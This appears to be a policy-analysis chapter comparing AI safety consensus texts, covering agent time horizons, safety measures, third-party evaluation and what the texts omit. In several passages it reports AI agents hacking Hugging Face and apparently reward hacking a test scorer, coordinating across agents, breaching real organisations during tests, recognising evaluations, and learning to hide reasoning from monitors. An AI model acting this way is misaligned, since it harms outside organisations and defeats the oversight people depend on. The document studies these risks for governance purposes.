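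METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes at 50% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the International AI Safety Report. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. That is at least 4.5 times GPT-5's horizon, after about seven months. The trend cited in the chapter would have produced a doubling, to about seven hours.

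The comparison is slightly uneven because METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. If the 214-minute figure is too high, the comparison would tend to understate the growth. The faster pace also appears at 80% success, where the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

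But a 16-hour horizon is still a long way from the persistence that loss of control would require. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If it gets through 16 hours half the time, it would get through a week's worth, or 168 hours, with probability

$$0.5^{168/16} \approx 0.0007,$$

or less than one time in a thousand. And METR's tasks do not involve people trying to stop the agent. By this reckoning, the chapter's judgment about sustained operation still held for a single agent in the spring, although the chapter never says how long "long-term" is. The calculation ignores agents that correct their mistakes or pass unfinished work to one another.

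In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and worked together. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April.

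In hindsight, the chapter's weakest claim is that models showing such behaviour typically fail in basic ways or get caught. The agents at Hugging Face succeeded, and their victim noticed before their developer did. The claim that researchers had seen these behaviours only in rudimentary form in specific laboratory settings was also out of date within six months. But Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and warned that the relevant abilities were improving and might escape notice in tests.

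The chapter had also described the likely cause of the Hugging Face attack, *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what the developers wanted. After investigating the attack, METR judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The attack also fit the chapter's three-factor structure, since ability, propensity and opportunity all contributed. However, the opportunity arose in a test, whereas the chapter's discussion of environments concentrates on deployed systems, such as those in energy grids and financial networks. A company could follow every suggestion about deployment and still give a dangerous agent an opportunity to cause harm during an evaluation.

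### Other wordings, other thresholds

The 2025 text from the Singapore Conference on AI quotes the safety report's sentence about the three camps and treats the diversity of opinion as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk, which does not require settling which camp is right. When Casper and Mindermann revised the text in July 2026, they made systems that resist oversight one of their three most critical priorities. That ranking is a judgment about urgency and does not depend on a probability.

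The UN panel's report of the same month directly states warnings that the International AI Safety Report would attribute to "some experts", such as those about catastrophic outcomes and about agents that violate instructions. A minister would probably find the UN report more alarming, though neither report gives a probability.

Definitions of loss of control have diverged more than forecasts of it. The 2025 Singapore text includes both passive and active loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which draws on methods from safety engineering, compares the safety report's definition with the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Like the lower threshold that the UN panel adopted in September, it does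 not require that control be hard to recover. Stix and colleagues looked for a common definition in the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no adequate basis for one.

These thresholds matter in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier models should identify, respond to and report. OpenAI contained its agents in July, so no loss of control occurred under the safety report's definition, though one probably did under the UN panel's September definition.

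## Safety measures that recur from one document to the next

Experts who disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI often name the same precautions. The table codes ten measures in seven documents, using the strongest wording in each:

- *Called for*: the writers ask governments or developers to adopt the measure.
- *Priority*: they ask for research on it.
- *Described*: they report on it without asking anyone to act.
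- *Absent*: they do not mention it. Only the Beijing statement, which is about a page long, gets this code.

A dash marks a cell without a code. A long document may still cover the measure briefly or under another name. The Singapore columns leave out the 2026 companion report on agents.

| Measure | Safety report 2026 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | UN panel, July 2026 |
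|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds or red lines | Described | Priority | Priority | Called for | Called for | Called for | Described |
| Third-party evaluation | Described | Priority | Priority | Absent | Called for | Called for | Described |
| Monitoring of deployed systems | Described | Priority | Priority | Absent | Called for | Called for | Described |
| Safety cases | Described | – | Priority | Called for | Called for | Called for | – |
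| Incident reporting | Described | – | Priority | Absent | Called for | – | Described |
| Societal resilience | Described | Priority | Priority | Absent | Called for | – | – |
| Open-weight safeguards | Described | – | Priority | Absent | – | – | Described |
| Interpretability | Described | Priority | Priority | Absent | – | – | – |
| Information security | – | Priority | Priority | Absent | – | Called for | – |
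| Hardware-based verification | – | Priority | Priority | Absent | Priority | – | – |

Thresholds appear in every column, and third-party evaluation and monitoring appear in every column except Beijing's. The Beijing signatories wanted an international audit of countries' AI rules, but left developers to demonstrate that their own systems were safe.

A measure's code depends more on the type of document than on how strongly the writers support the measure. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel make no recommendations, so most of the measures they cover can only be coded "described". The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, so the most it can do is ask for studies. The dialogue signatories can make demands. The same measure could therefore be coded differently in the Venice statement and the Singapore Consensus, even if someone who contributed to both had not changed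 their mind.

Repetition across the columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents share sources and participants. Both Singapore texts draw on the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations panel cites the 2026 safety report, including for the evidence dilemma. The three dialogue statements share their conveners. The seven columns therefore come from about three sources, and Bengio took part in all of them. The 2025 Singapore organisers also drew on some other material, including agendas by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST.

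Casper and Mindermann list five directions that they think apply to every kind of risk, from cyberattacks to children's safety. Four are in the table: agreed thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, shared incident reporting and hardware-based verification. The fifth is organisational safety, meaning whether a company has the people and procedures to act on bad news about its own system. They note that a company that finds worrying behaviour may escalate the finding quickly or play it down in favour of other priorities. Outside checks of how companies handle such findings are still uncommon.

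### How the commonest measures work

To set a **risk threshold**, a developer picks an indicator, such as how much a model helps testers carry out a cyberattack, and decides in advance what to do if the result passes a certain level. It might add safeguards or withhold the model. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own thresholds. But developers can also move their thresholds. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies revised their safety frameworks after their models had crossed earlier thresholds, or when regulations took effect. They want companies and governments to set thresholds together, and argue that even competitors could gain by sharing them.

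**Monitoring** continues after release, partly because tests miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 10,000. The chance that a tester who runs 1,000 conversations sees it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or less than one in ten. If the public then holds a million conversations a day with the model, it will happen about 100 times a day.

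A monitor can check what users type, as well as the model's answers, written reasoning, and internal activity. It may block an output, log it for a person to read, or flag unusual patterns. Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Determined users can evade monitoring by splitting a job between several accounts. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that passes the monitor, the model may learn to hide its real reasoning, and the monitor will then miss problems. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor use in this way.

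**A safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To argue that a chatbot is safe enough with respect to biological weapons, a developer might claim that it filtered the training data so the model knows little about dangerous pathogens, that the model refuses most requests for what it does know, and that monitors catch most of the rest. Critics can then challenge each step. A safety case also shows the developer's assumptions, which a list of test scores does not.

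The quantitative safety cases that the Venice signatories asked for may not be possible yet. Almost two years later, Casper and Mindermann wrote that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. Methods that put numerical limits on bad behaviour, like those engineers use for jet engines, do not yet work for leading models. A government that imposed the Venice rule today would probably have to block every model above the threshold or accept weaker arguments than the signatories wanted.

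**Incident reporting** collects records of failures from many companies in one place. Casper and Mindermann compare it to aircraft makers pooling accident data, which helps all of them because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. But someone has to notice the harm first. In one study they cite, posts about emotional dependence on chatbots rose sharply in a forum for ChatGPT users almost six months before mainstream journalists reported on such dependence. A company that waited for formal complaints could have missed this early sign.

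### The Singapore research areas

The 2025 text from the Singapore Conference on AI covers three areas that follow the life of an AI system: risk assessment, development and control. The conference intended each area to catch some of the problems that the previous one missed.

Development follows the steps of ordinary safety engineering. Engineers specify how a system should behave, check that people would want that behaviour, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Development can fail at the first step even if the others go well. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them. OpenAI's tests missed this problem in April 2025, when a version of GPT-4o affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

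Societal resilience, the fourth area in 2026, was the last part of the control area in the 2025 text. Casper and Mindermann moved it out, along with the monitoring of AI across society. They also added a part on infrastructure for agents, such as ways to identify them online. The new area includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders, public education about scams and fake content, and plans for recovering after an attack. Some of these measures would also help against harms unrelated to AI.

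In 2025 the metrology of AI risk, meaning the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, had its own section. The 2026 contents list does not include it, although measurement problems come up throughout the new text. Casper and Mindermann write that AI auditing is still immature and that developers regularly "game" and outgrow the standard tests.

They are more specific about technical safeguards than earlier documents were. For open-weight models, they report an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models given safeguards after the main training. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge held up for only several hundred steps of deliberate retraining, which takes little work. They conclude that data filtering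 is the better safeguard at present, though nobody yet knows which abilities it works for.

Casper and Mindermann are less confident about interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They say it is unclear whether the new techniques beat simpler methods, though some developers use them to supplement their tests. They warn more sharply about research on using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, which could help people control powerful systems but could also help companies build systems that people can no longer monitor. An expert could therefore accept that both subjects belong on the agenda and still doubt that either deserves much money.

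The research areas also differ in how much work remains. For AI-generated sexual images of children, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They consider assessing loss of control still more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. A single list of priorities covers both, although a research grant could do much more for the second than for the first.

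Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but companies lacked the incentive to do it. If so, better safeguards would not have prevented those incidents, but rules or liability might have. They concede that research alone is far from sufficient and ask policymakers for more transparency and reporting. Which policies would make companies use what researchers already know was outside the scope of their project.

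### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 companion report covers systems that act, and its principles are closer to instructions than to research topics.

| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | 1. Least privilege | Give an agent only the access that its current task needs |
| | 2. Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted, and on whose authority |
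| | 3. Auditability | Keep records from which people can reconstruct its actions |
| Testing and deployment | 4. Validated deployment | Match testing to the agent's autonomy, and set conditions for release and withdrawal |
| | 5. Adversarial resilience | Prepare the agent to withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | 6. Multi-agent stability | Stop errors from spreading and growing between agents |
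| Operation and monitoring | 7. Runtime assurance | Check the agent while it works, and contain it if its behaviour drifts |
| | 8. Interruptibility | Keep a way to stop it or reverse its actions that it cannot disable |
| | 9. Legibility | Let people examine how it reached its decisions |
| | 10. Human oversight | Require human review before high-stakes or irreversible actions |

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security, but agents change how it works. Administrators used to set a program's permissions once, whereas Casper and Mindermann describe permissions that change with the task. For example, an agent booking a flight might get access to a payment card for that purchase and lose it immediately afterwards.

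Keeping an agent in a closed environment follows the same principle. Anthropic argues that the environment needs two barriers, one around files and one around the network, because if either is missing, an agent that a hacker has taken over could get past the other. OpenAI has said that its coding agents run with network access off by default and can edit only the files in their workspace.

Developers alone cannot enforce limits on what AI agents can do. Huawei's cloud business warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so a hacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine. It advised users "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". Casper and Mindermann therefore say that those who build agents should limit what each tool can do, those who deploy them should decide which actions need fresh approval,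 and cloud providers should supply the isolated environments.

China's industry ministry, Singapore's media regulator and NIST in the United States have each published similar guidance. This is somewhat better evidence of independent agreement than the table above, since each institution wrote its guidance for its own purposes. It is still limited evidence about AI, because they could all have taken the rule from the same computer security textbooks.

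Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory and say that developers and countries agree less here than on better-established AI risks. Practices for groups of agents are among the least developed, and a group of agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The last principle, human oversight, is hard to enforce because, according to the United Nations, nobody has yet turned it into a measurable requirement.

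### When experts rate the measures

The agreed texts do not show how many experts support each measure, or how strongly. Two surveys asked experts directly.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey conducted before the Bletchley summit. The survey went to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do.

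Respondents agreed, on average, with all 50 statements. Five had the support of 98% of respondents, namely that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits of their models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people attack their systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming). The least-supported statements included telling other companies before releasing a powerful model, letting rival companies examine one's models, and avoiding sudden jumps in capability. These would have been a greater burden on a company, since they involved helping competitors or moving more slowly.

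The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before agents were in wide use. Respondents also did not have to prioritize, so they could strongly agree with every statement even if no company had the staff to do all 50 things well. The 98% figure means that all but one of the 51 respondents agreed, which is striking, but Schuett and colleagues had selected the people they asked.

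The second survey comes closer to the Singapore agenda, because it covered which research to do first. *Expert Survey* (2025), which Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports how 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They rated each area's importance and its tractability, meaning how much progress more work on it would bring. An important problem that nobody knows how to approach would therefore score lower than one where money would help.

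Areas near the top included predicting which abilities appear as developers scale models up, testing whether models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, testing for deception and related behaviour, and monitoring agents. Three of these four are about finding out what a system can or would do. The result supports the Singapore writers' decision to make risk assessment a separate area. But with only 53 people rating 105 areas, small differences in rank mean little.

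Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that their contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research. A similar survey of the group would have given funders a ranking and shown which topics the contributors disagreed about.

### Third-party evaluation, question by question

Third-party evaluation was among the most popular measures in the 2023 survey, and it appears in six of the seven documents. The documents agree less on the details a government would need to put it into practice, such as what should happen if an outside tester finds, three weeks before a planned release, that a model can guide a beginner through a hard step in making a pathogen.

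A government institute, a non-profit or a commercial auditor might test the models, but there are few of each. The United Nations panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic" and says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the leading models. Schuett and colleagues' respondents endorsed audits that the company itself would commission, choosing and presumably paying the auditor.

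Testers also depend on developers for some of their tools. Anthropic built Petri, in which one AI system creates realistic situations for another and a third scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in its own independent testing. Sharing a tool saves effort and lets others repeat the test, but if Petri fails to detect a problem, Anthropic and the institute may both miss it.

Safety tests could cover a model's abilities, its tendency to use them, the safeguards around it, or the company's own procedures. The UN panel argues that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, instead of the model alone. Casper and Mindermann provide good evidence for this view, reporting that agents are often more willing to carry out harmful requests than the same language model is as a chatbot. A model could therefore pass its tests as a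 chatbot and fail after a customer connects it to a laboratory's ordering system. Testing every such combination before release would be impossible, so somebody has to decide which ones matter enough to test.

Testers can be given different levels of access to a model. With the least access, a tester types in questions as a customer would. A tester with more access might receive a version of the model without its trained refusals, which shows what a user could get after defeating the safeguards. With access to the weights, a tester can alter the model slightly to see whether hidden abilities appear. The Venice signatories also wanted auditors to have access to a company's staff and records.

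Casper and Mindermann report a firm academic consensus that deeper access allows better scrutiny. They think a secure facility could reconcile deeper access with trade secrets. Testers would run their tests without seeing the weights, and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, because a developer that knew could train its model to pass. Researchers know that such facilities are possible, but few exist, and researchers still disagree or are unsure about what level of access each kind of test requires.

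Access would not solve every problem. When Apollo Research, an independent testing group, examined a Claude 4.6 model for Anthropic, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. In the pathogen example, finding the dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding nothing could mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the test, or that the tester asked the wrong questions. Casper and Mindermann say that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

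The documents differ most on what should happen when a model fails a test. Under the Venice proposal, a state could let independent experts stop a model's release if a finding about pathogens put it above an early-warning threshold. Casper and Mindermann leave it to further research to determine how companies and regulators should use audit results in their decisions. Their companion report asks those who deploy an agent to set the conditions for using it, but an outside tester has no power to enforce them. The UN panel describes the lack of independent testers but does not propose what they should be able to do.

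Companies have a reason to prefer the weaker versions, since they can lose customers during a delay of a few months. The stronger version also has risks. A tester with the power to block a release could block a useful model because of a flawed test, and the company's rivals would have a reason to lobby that tester. A rule could reduce these risks by letting the developer fix the fault and ask for a second test, or appeal to a different group of experts, though that would take longer than three weeks.

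Experts can support third-party evaluation without taking a position on what a company should do if its model fails. A company could commission an audit, learn that its model had failed, release it on schedule, and still fully comply with the audit statement in the 2023 survey.

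## What is left out or softened to reach agreement

Consensus statements leave out details, such as what happens after a failed audit, and also whole subjects. The writers may set a scope that excludes a subject, avoid one that would be too damaging to a participant, or include it in a milder form.

### Excluded by scope

In a footnote to the 2026 safety report, Bengio's team said that its focus on "emerging risks" left out issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The team explained that it chose this focus because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest.

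Thin evidence does not fully explain which risks Bengio and colleagues selected. They write that there is now robust evidence that AI-generated media causes harm, yet they kept a chapter on it. Their other criterion, that a risk must arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, explains that chapter somewhat better, since convincing fake video depends on recent models. It is less clear why companion chatbots meet that criterion and biased chatbots do not.

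Some of the dropped subjects still come up in discussions of other topics. The 2026 edition explains that power shortages could slow AI progress, but not how AI's growth affects emissions. Copyright comes up because companies that keep their training data secret may be hiding their use of protected works.

The footnote's "such as" also covers at least one unnamed subject, market concentration and single points of failure, which had a chapter in the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition keeps the engineering half of that chapter as a short warning that a few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could spread across all of them. The other half, on the effects of a few companies dominating the market, no longer has a heading.

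The Singapore Conference on AI excluded all policy research from its 2025 text, while acknowledging that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. The 2026 revision kept this rule. The rule avoids arguments about regulation among people from rival countries and companies, but it also excludes questions that researchers could study without taking sides, such as whether a reporting law leads companies to disclose more incidents.

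### What costs nobody much

Both Singapore texts point to "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can work together on safety. The model is again aircraft makers, which share safety information. For AI, the texts suggest certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. In 2025 these areas covered information that it would be in developers' own interest to share. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann described them as areas where developers can collaborate with minimal risk, and wrote that agreeing on research priorities often serves every party at "little to no competitive cost".

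The organisers did not limit the agenda to these areas, and they state that it also covers subjects on which companies compete. But highlighting them favours some measures over others. Let *b*<sub>i</sub> be what a measure is worth to company *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> what it costs that company, and *E* what it is worth to everyone else. The measure is in the companies' mutual interest if

$$b_i > c_i \quad \text{for every company } i,$$

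but it is worth taking for society as a whole if

$$\sum_i b_i + E > \sum_i c_i.$$

Suppose three companies consider testing their models for an extra month. The delay would cost each company 10 units, save each one 4 in avoided scandals, and spare the public harm worth 100. The total benefit of 112 exceeds the total cost of 30, but each company would lose 6 by agreeing.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think that such cases are common. People outside the companies bear many of the harms, such as the victims of fake sexual images, and a company that delays a release to test it may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Measures that pass the mutual-interest test are therefore often ones that companies already have some reason to take, while costly measures with large public benefits fail it.

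Nobody at the Singapore meeting could compel a company or a government to do anything. Such a group may be able to agree only on measures that require little sacrifice, though cooperating on these could make it easier to agree on more demanding ones later. The highlighted areas are a reasonable place for competitors to start cooperating, but a poor guide to which measures matter most.

### Softer wording

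Red lines went from a demand to a research topic in later consensus texts. In Beijing in 2024, Bengio and the other signatories said that no AI system should cross any of five red lines. A year later he was on the planning committee for the Singapore conference, whose text lists "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" as future work. In the 2026 revision of that text, defining red lines that are clear enough to apply is a priority. The 2026 safety report includes red lines as one entry in a table of ways to reduce risk, with a comment that they are hard to agree on and enforce.

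These documents have different purposes, so Bengio did not have to change his mind between them. Someone who wants a ban can sincerely support research on how to define it, because an undefined ban is hard to enforce. But someone who opposes a ban can support the same research, and a government could fund it for years without prohibiting anything.

The 2025 Singapore text opens with a debate about how to ensure that AI is "safe, i.e., trustworthy, reliable, and secure". Customers want all three qualities, so a company or a trade ministry can easily accept this definition. But it is narrow, because a government's system for tracking dissidents could be reliable, secure against hackers and trusted by the officials who use it, and still harm the people it tracks. The organisers claimed no wider authority for their definitions. The 2026 introduction drops the phrase, although the subtitle keeps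 the three words.

Wording can also become stronger when a second group of contributors revises a text. In 2025 the conference wrote that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". Casper and Mindermann changed this to "does not adequately cover some severe risks" and added that investment in AI's capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

The wording of a statement can also leave out who is responsible. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the UN panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a habit of flattering users. He argues that companies trained the chatbots in a way that encouraged flattery, and executives released them. He finds the same omission in official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to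 "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision removed "human-defined", and the UN panel's definition does not mention objectives.

Salvaggio blames the panel's search for a neutral consensus and Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks draws attention to what systems can do and away from the people who build them. His own history of the definitions weakens the first explanation, since the OECD had removed humans from its definition almost three years before the panel reported. The safety report, which Bengio also chairs, weakens the second by attributing sycophancy to training models on human approval, which is close to Salvaggio's account. He is more convincing about the effect on readers, because a minister who reads that chatbots developed a bad habit has less reason to ask which company trained them.

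### Six subjects that are hard to find

Some of the most disputed questions about advanced AI barely appear in the two largest consensus texts of 2026. In the table, "no heading" means no chapter, section or listed policy priority covers the subject, though the text may mention it.

| Subject | Safety report, February 2026 | Singapore Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or capping development | Described as a policy of some companies | No heading |
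| Numerical probabilities | Given for the pace of AI progress, not for loss of control | Attacks "possible within months or years" |
| Liability | Discussed as an open question | A general call for accountability |
| Military AI | No heading | No heading |
| Concentration of power | No heading, scattered remarks | No heading |
| Gradual loss of human influence | A footnote and a remark about evidence gaps | Covered where AI systems supervise other AI systems |

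Bengio and colleagues describe the 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Magic, under which the companies would halt development in some circumstances if a model crossed their highest thresholds. They also mention slower deployment as a way to give workers time to adapt. They do not examine a government-imposed cap in similar detail. Their rule against recommending policies does not prevent them from doing so, because they assess another policy, which sets requirements according to how much computing power a developer used to train a model. They warn that this measure may miss models that gain ability by using more computing power after training. They could have examined a cap in the same way, asking how inspectors would measure compliance and how companies might evade it.

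Bengio and colleagues give numbers for the disagreement over whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two, but describe the one about loss of control only in words. On the first, the median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Casper and Mindermann write that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", which is as vague as the UN panel's "may".

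Of the six, the safety report discusses **liability** most fully. Some experts think it will be essential for protecting victims. But a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design decision, and responsibility may lie with the developer, the company that built an application, the business that deployed it or the user. Agents make liability harder to assign because they act with less supervision.

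**Military AI** partly falls outside the documents' categories. The safety report treats chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks by groups linked to states as malicious use. An army that uses AI to choose targets within its own rules is not misusing it in that sense. Some military systems are also built for a single task, so a report on general-purpose AI would not cover them.

**Concentration of power** is one of the impacts that the 2026 edition reviews, according to its Indian foreword, but the main text has only scattered remarks on it. AI may shift income from workers to shareholders, for example, and governments that use it to analyse large amounts of data could also use it for surveillance and social control. The UN panel addresses the subject more directly. Its co-chairs' introductory letter, which Salvaggio quotes, refers to power in the hands of "a handful of companies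 and a handful of governments".

Two of the safety report's writers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, even if no AI system seizes control. In the report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they affect society as a whole, but they call this "highly speculative". Douglas and Duvenaud may have lost the argument, or they may have agreed that the evidence was too weak to justify a chapter.

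That remark and the comment on the weaknesses of red lines are the closest the documents come to arguing against covering a subject more fully. Otherwise, they mention these six subjects briefly or give them no heading. A minister who has heard calls for a cap on development therefore cannot learn from them whether the contributors thought a cap was a bad idea, could not agree on one, or never discussed it.

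### Division of labour, or a tilt?

The division of labour that Bengio describes, in which the UN panel covers the wider effects of AI, may explain the gaps. A report that tried to cover everything would be longer and shallower. Bengio has a leading role in both projects, so he can see what each leaves to the other.

The dates fit this explanation less well. The planning phase of the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the UN did not invite applications for its panel until September. If Bengio's team settled the scope during the planning phase, they were relying on a body that had no members yet. For five months after the safety report came out, governments had no published view from the panel on the dropped subjects.

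The panel has not covered everything either. According to Salvaggio, its preliminary report treats copyright claims only as an obstacle to building AI capacity around the world, and contains almost nothing about the people who label training data and moderate content, apart from a reference to human-labelled data as "a bottleneck". If he is right, the panel's report does not properly replace the chapter on authors and artists that was dropped from the other report.

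The other explanation is that the search for agreement skews what policymakers see. The omissions affect both the present-harm and catastrophic-risk communities, so a tilt towards catastrophic risk would not explain them all. The safety report dropped bias and copyright, but it also has no assessment of a cap on development, no probability for loss of control and little on gradual loss of influence, which are subjects that people worried about catastrophe tend to raise.

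A tendency to avoid whatever would burden companies and governments most fits more of the pattern, including the silence about caps and the brief treatment of market power. It does not fit everything, since printing a probability hardly burdens a company, and liability, which could burden companies heavily, gets a fair discussion. Company reviewers are also an unlikely cause of the dropped chapters, because the 2025 edition covered copyright and market concentration even though 14 companies had reviewed the draft.

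Earlier drafts would help settle this. If the plan for the 2026 edition never included market concentration, the omission came from the choice of scope. If a draft included a section on it that was removed after the government nominees or companies commented, a tilt would be more likely. Comparing the Singapore organisers' 2025 consultation draft with the published text would also show which proposals the participants removed or weakened.

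None of these drafts or review comments appears to be public. Bengio's foreword mentions the consultation on scope, but not who asked for what. The clearest public account from a participant is still the two notes that Ireland's nominee attached to the interim report in 2024. Once a report is finished, the IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can trace how a sentence changed. If that is too much work for an AI panel, it could instead list the subjects it left out and say whether each was out of scope, short of evidence or too contentious to agree on.

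## Joint statements by people who disagree about the main danger

Panels can reach agreement by leaving out contested subjects, and people who fear different things can also reach it by leaving out their reasons. Someone who worries about biased hiring software and someone who worries about engineered pandemics can both sign a demand for outside audits, as long as they don't have to agree on why audits are needed. Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have tried this in several open letters, with mixed results.

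### The same rule for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. He was writing about political principles in a society whose members hold conflicting religions and philosophies. A believer may support freedom of conscience because he thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because she thinks the state should not judge beliefs. Both accept the principle as right, each for reasons from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

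The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest version in the 1990s, the *incompletely theorised agreement*. Judges often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of law. Citizens can support protecting endangered species even though some care about the animals themselves and others about the medicines they might yield. Sunstein noted that people can also share an abstract principle such as free speech and disagree about what it requires in a particular case.

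In a compromise, by contrast, each party gives up part of what it wants to get the rest. If one group wants audits every three months and another wants them once a year, they may settle on every six months, though neither thinks that interval is best. The result depends on bargaining strength, so a party that gains strength has a reason to reopen it. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether each party would still choose the rule if it could set policy alone.

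### The case for bridging the two communities

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, observed that research on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias seemed to belong to one community and research on superhuman AI to another. They argued that the two sets of issues were connected, and that researchers on each side had good reasons to take the other's work seriously. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, had proposed replacing the dispute between "presentists" and "futurists" with one between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, which would put many members of both factions on the same side.

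Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements to this divide. Such agreements suit cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon, and Stix and Maas believed AI policy met both conditions. They assumed that a united community influences policy more than separate subgroups do, and they thought time was short because the ways people framed AI policy would harden. They also thought that the disagreements were often exaggerated, since the near-term effects of AI also determine how vulnerable society will be to later dangers, and that any remaining disagreements could wait. They suggested starting with four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, the integrity of public debate, and protection from opaque systems that manipulate people.

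Stix and Maas based their case for unity on three older technologies. A public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley split nanotechnology researchers into camps that were caricatured, and Stix and Maas think the field lost a chance to influence policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems focused on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited them. These cases suggest that cohesion helps, but they are weaker evidence that a divided field can become cohesive by setting aside disagreements about reasons, because the biologists and the missile scientists mostly shared the same worry.

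Stix and Maas acknowledged several drawbacks. An agreement that nobody has explained may break down without warning when circumstances change. It may also stop a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. Worst of all, the groups may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", rather than on something useful, such as a certification scheme with named tests. Even a promising subject may lead to little. Both communities had campaigned on military AI before 2021, for example, yet neither the 2026 safety report nor the 2026 Singapore Consensus has a heading for it.

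Other researchers doubted that there were two communities to bridge. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that people use the distinction between near-term and long-term concerns inconsistently and that it captures the field's differing priorities poorly. Views vary separately on how capable AI will become, how certain the harms are and how extreme they would be. Someone might expect modest AI and severe harm, for example from a government that uses today's systems to track dissidents. A statement that bridges "near-term" and "long-term" concerns could still exclude that person.

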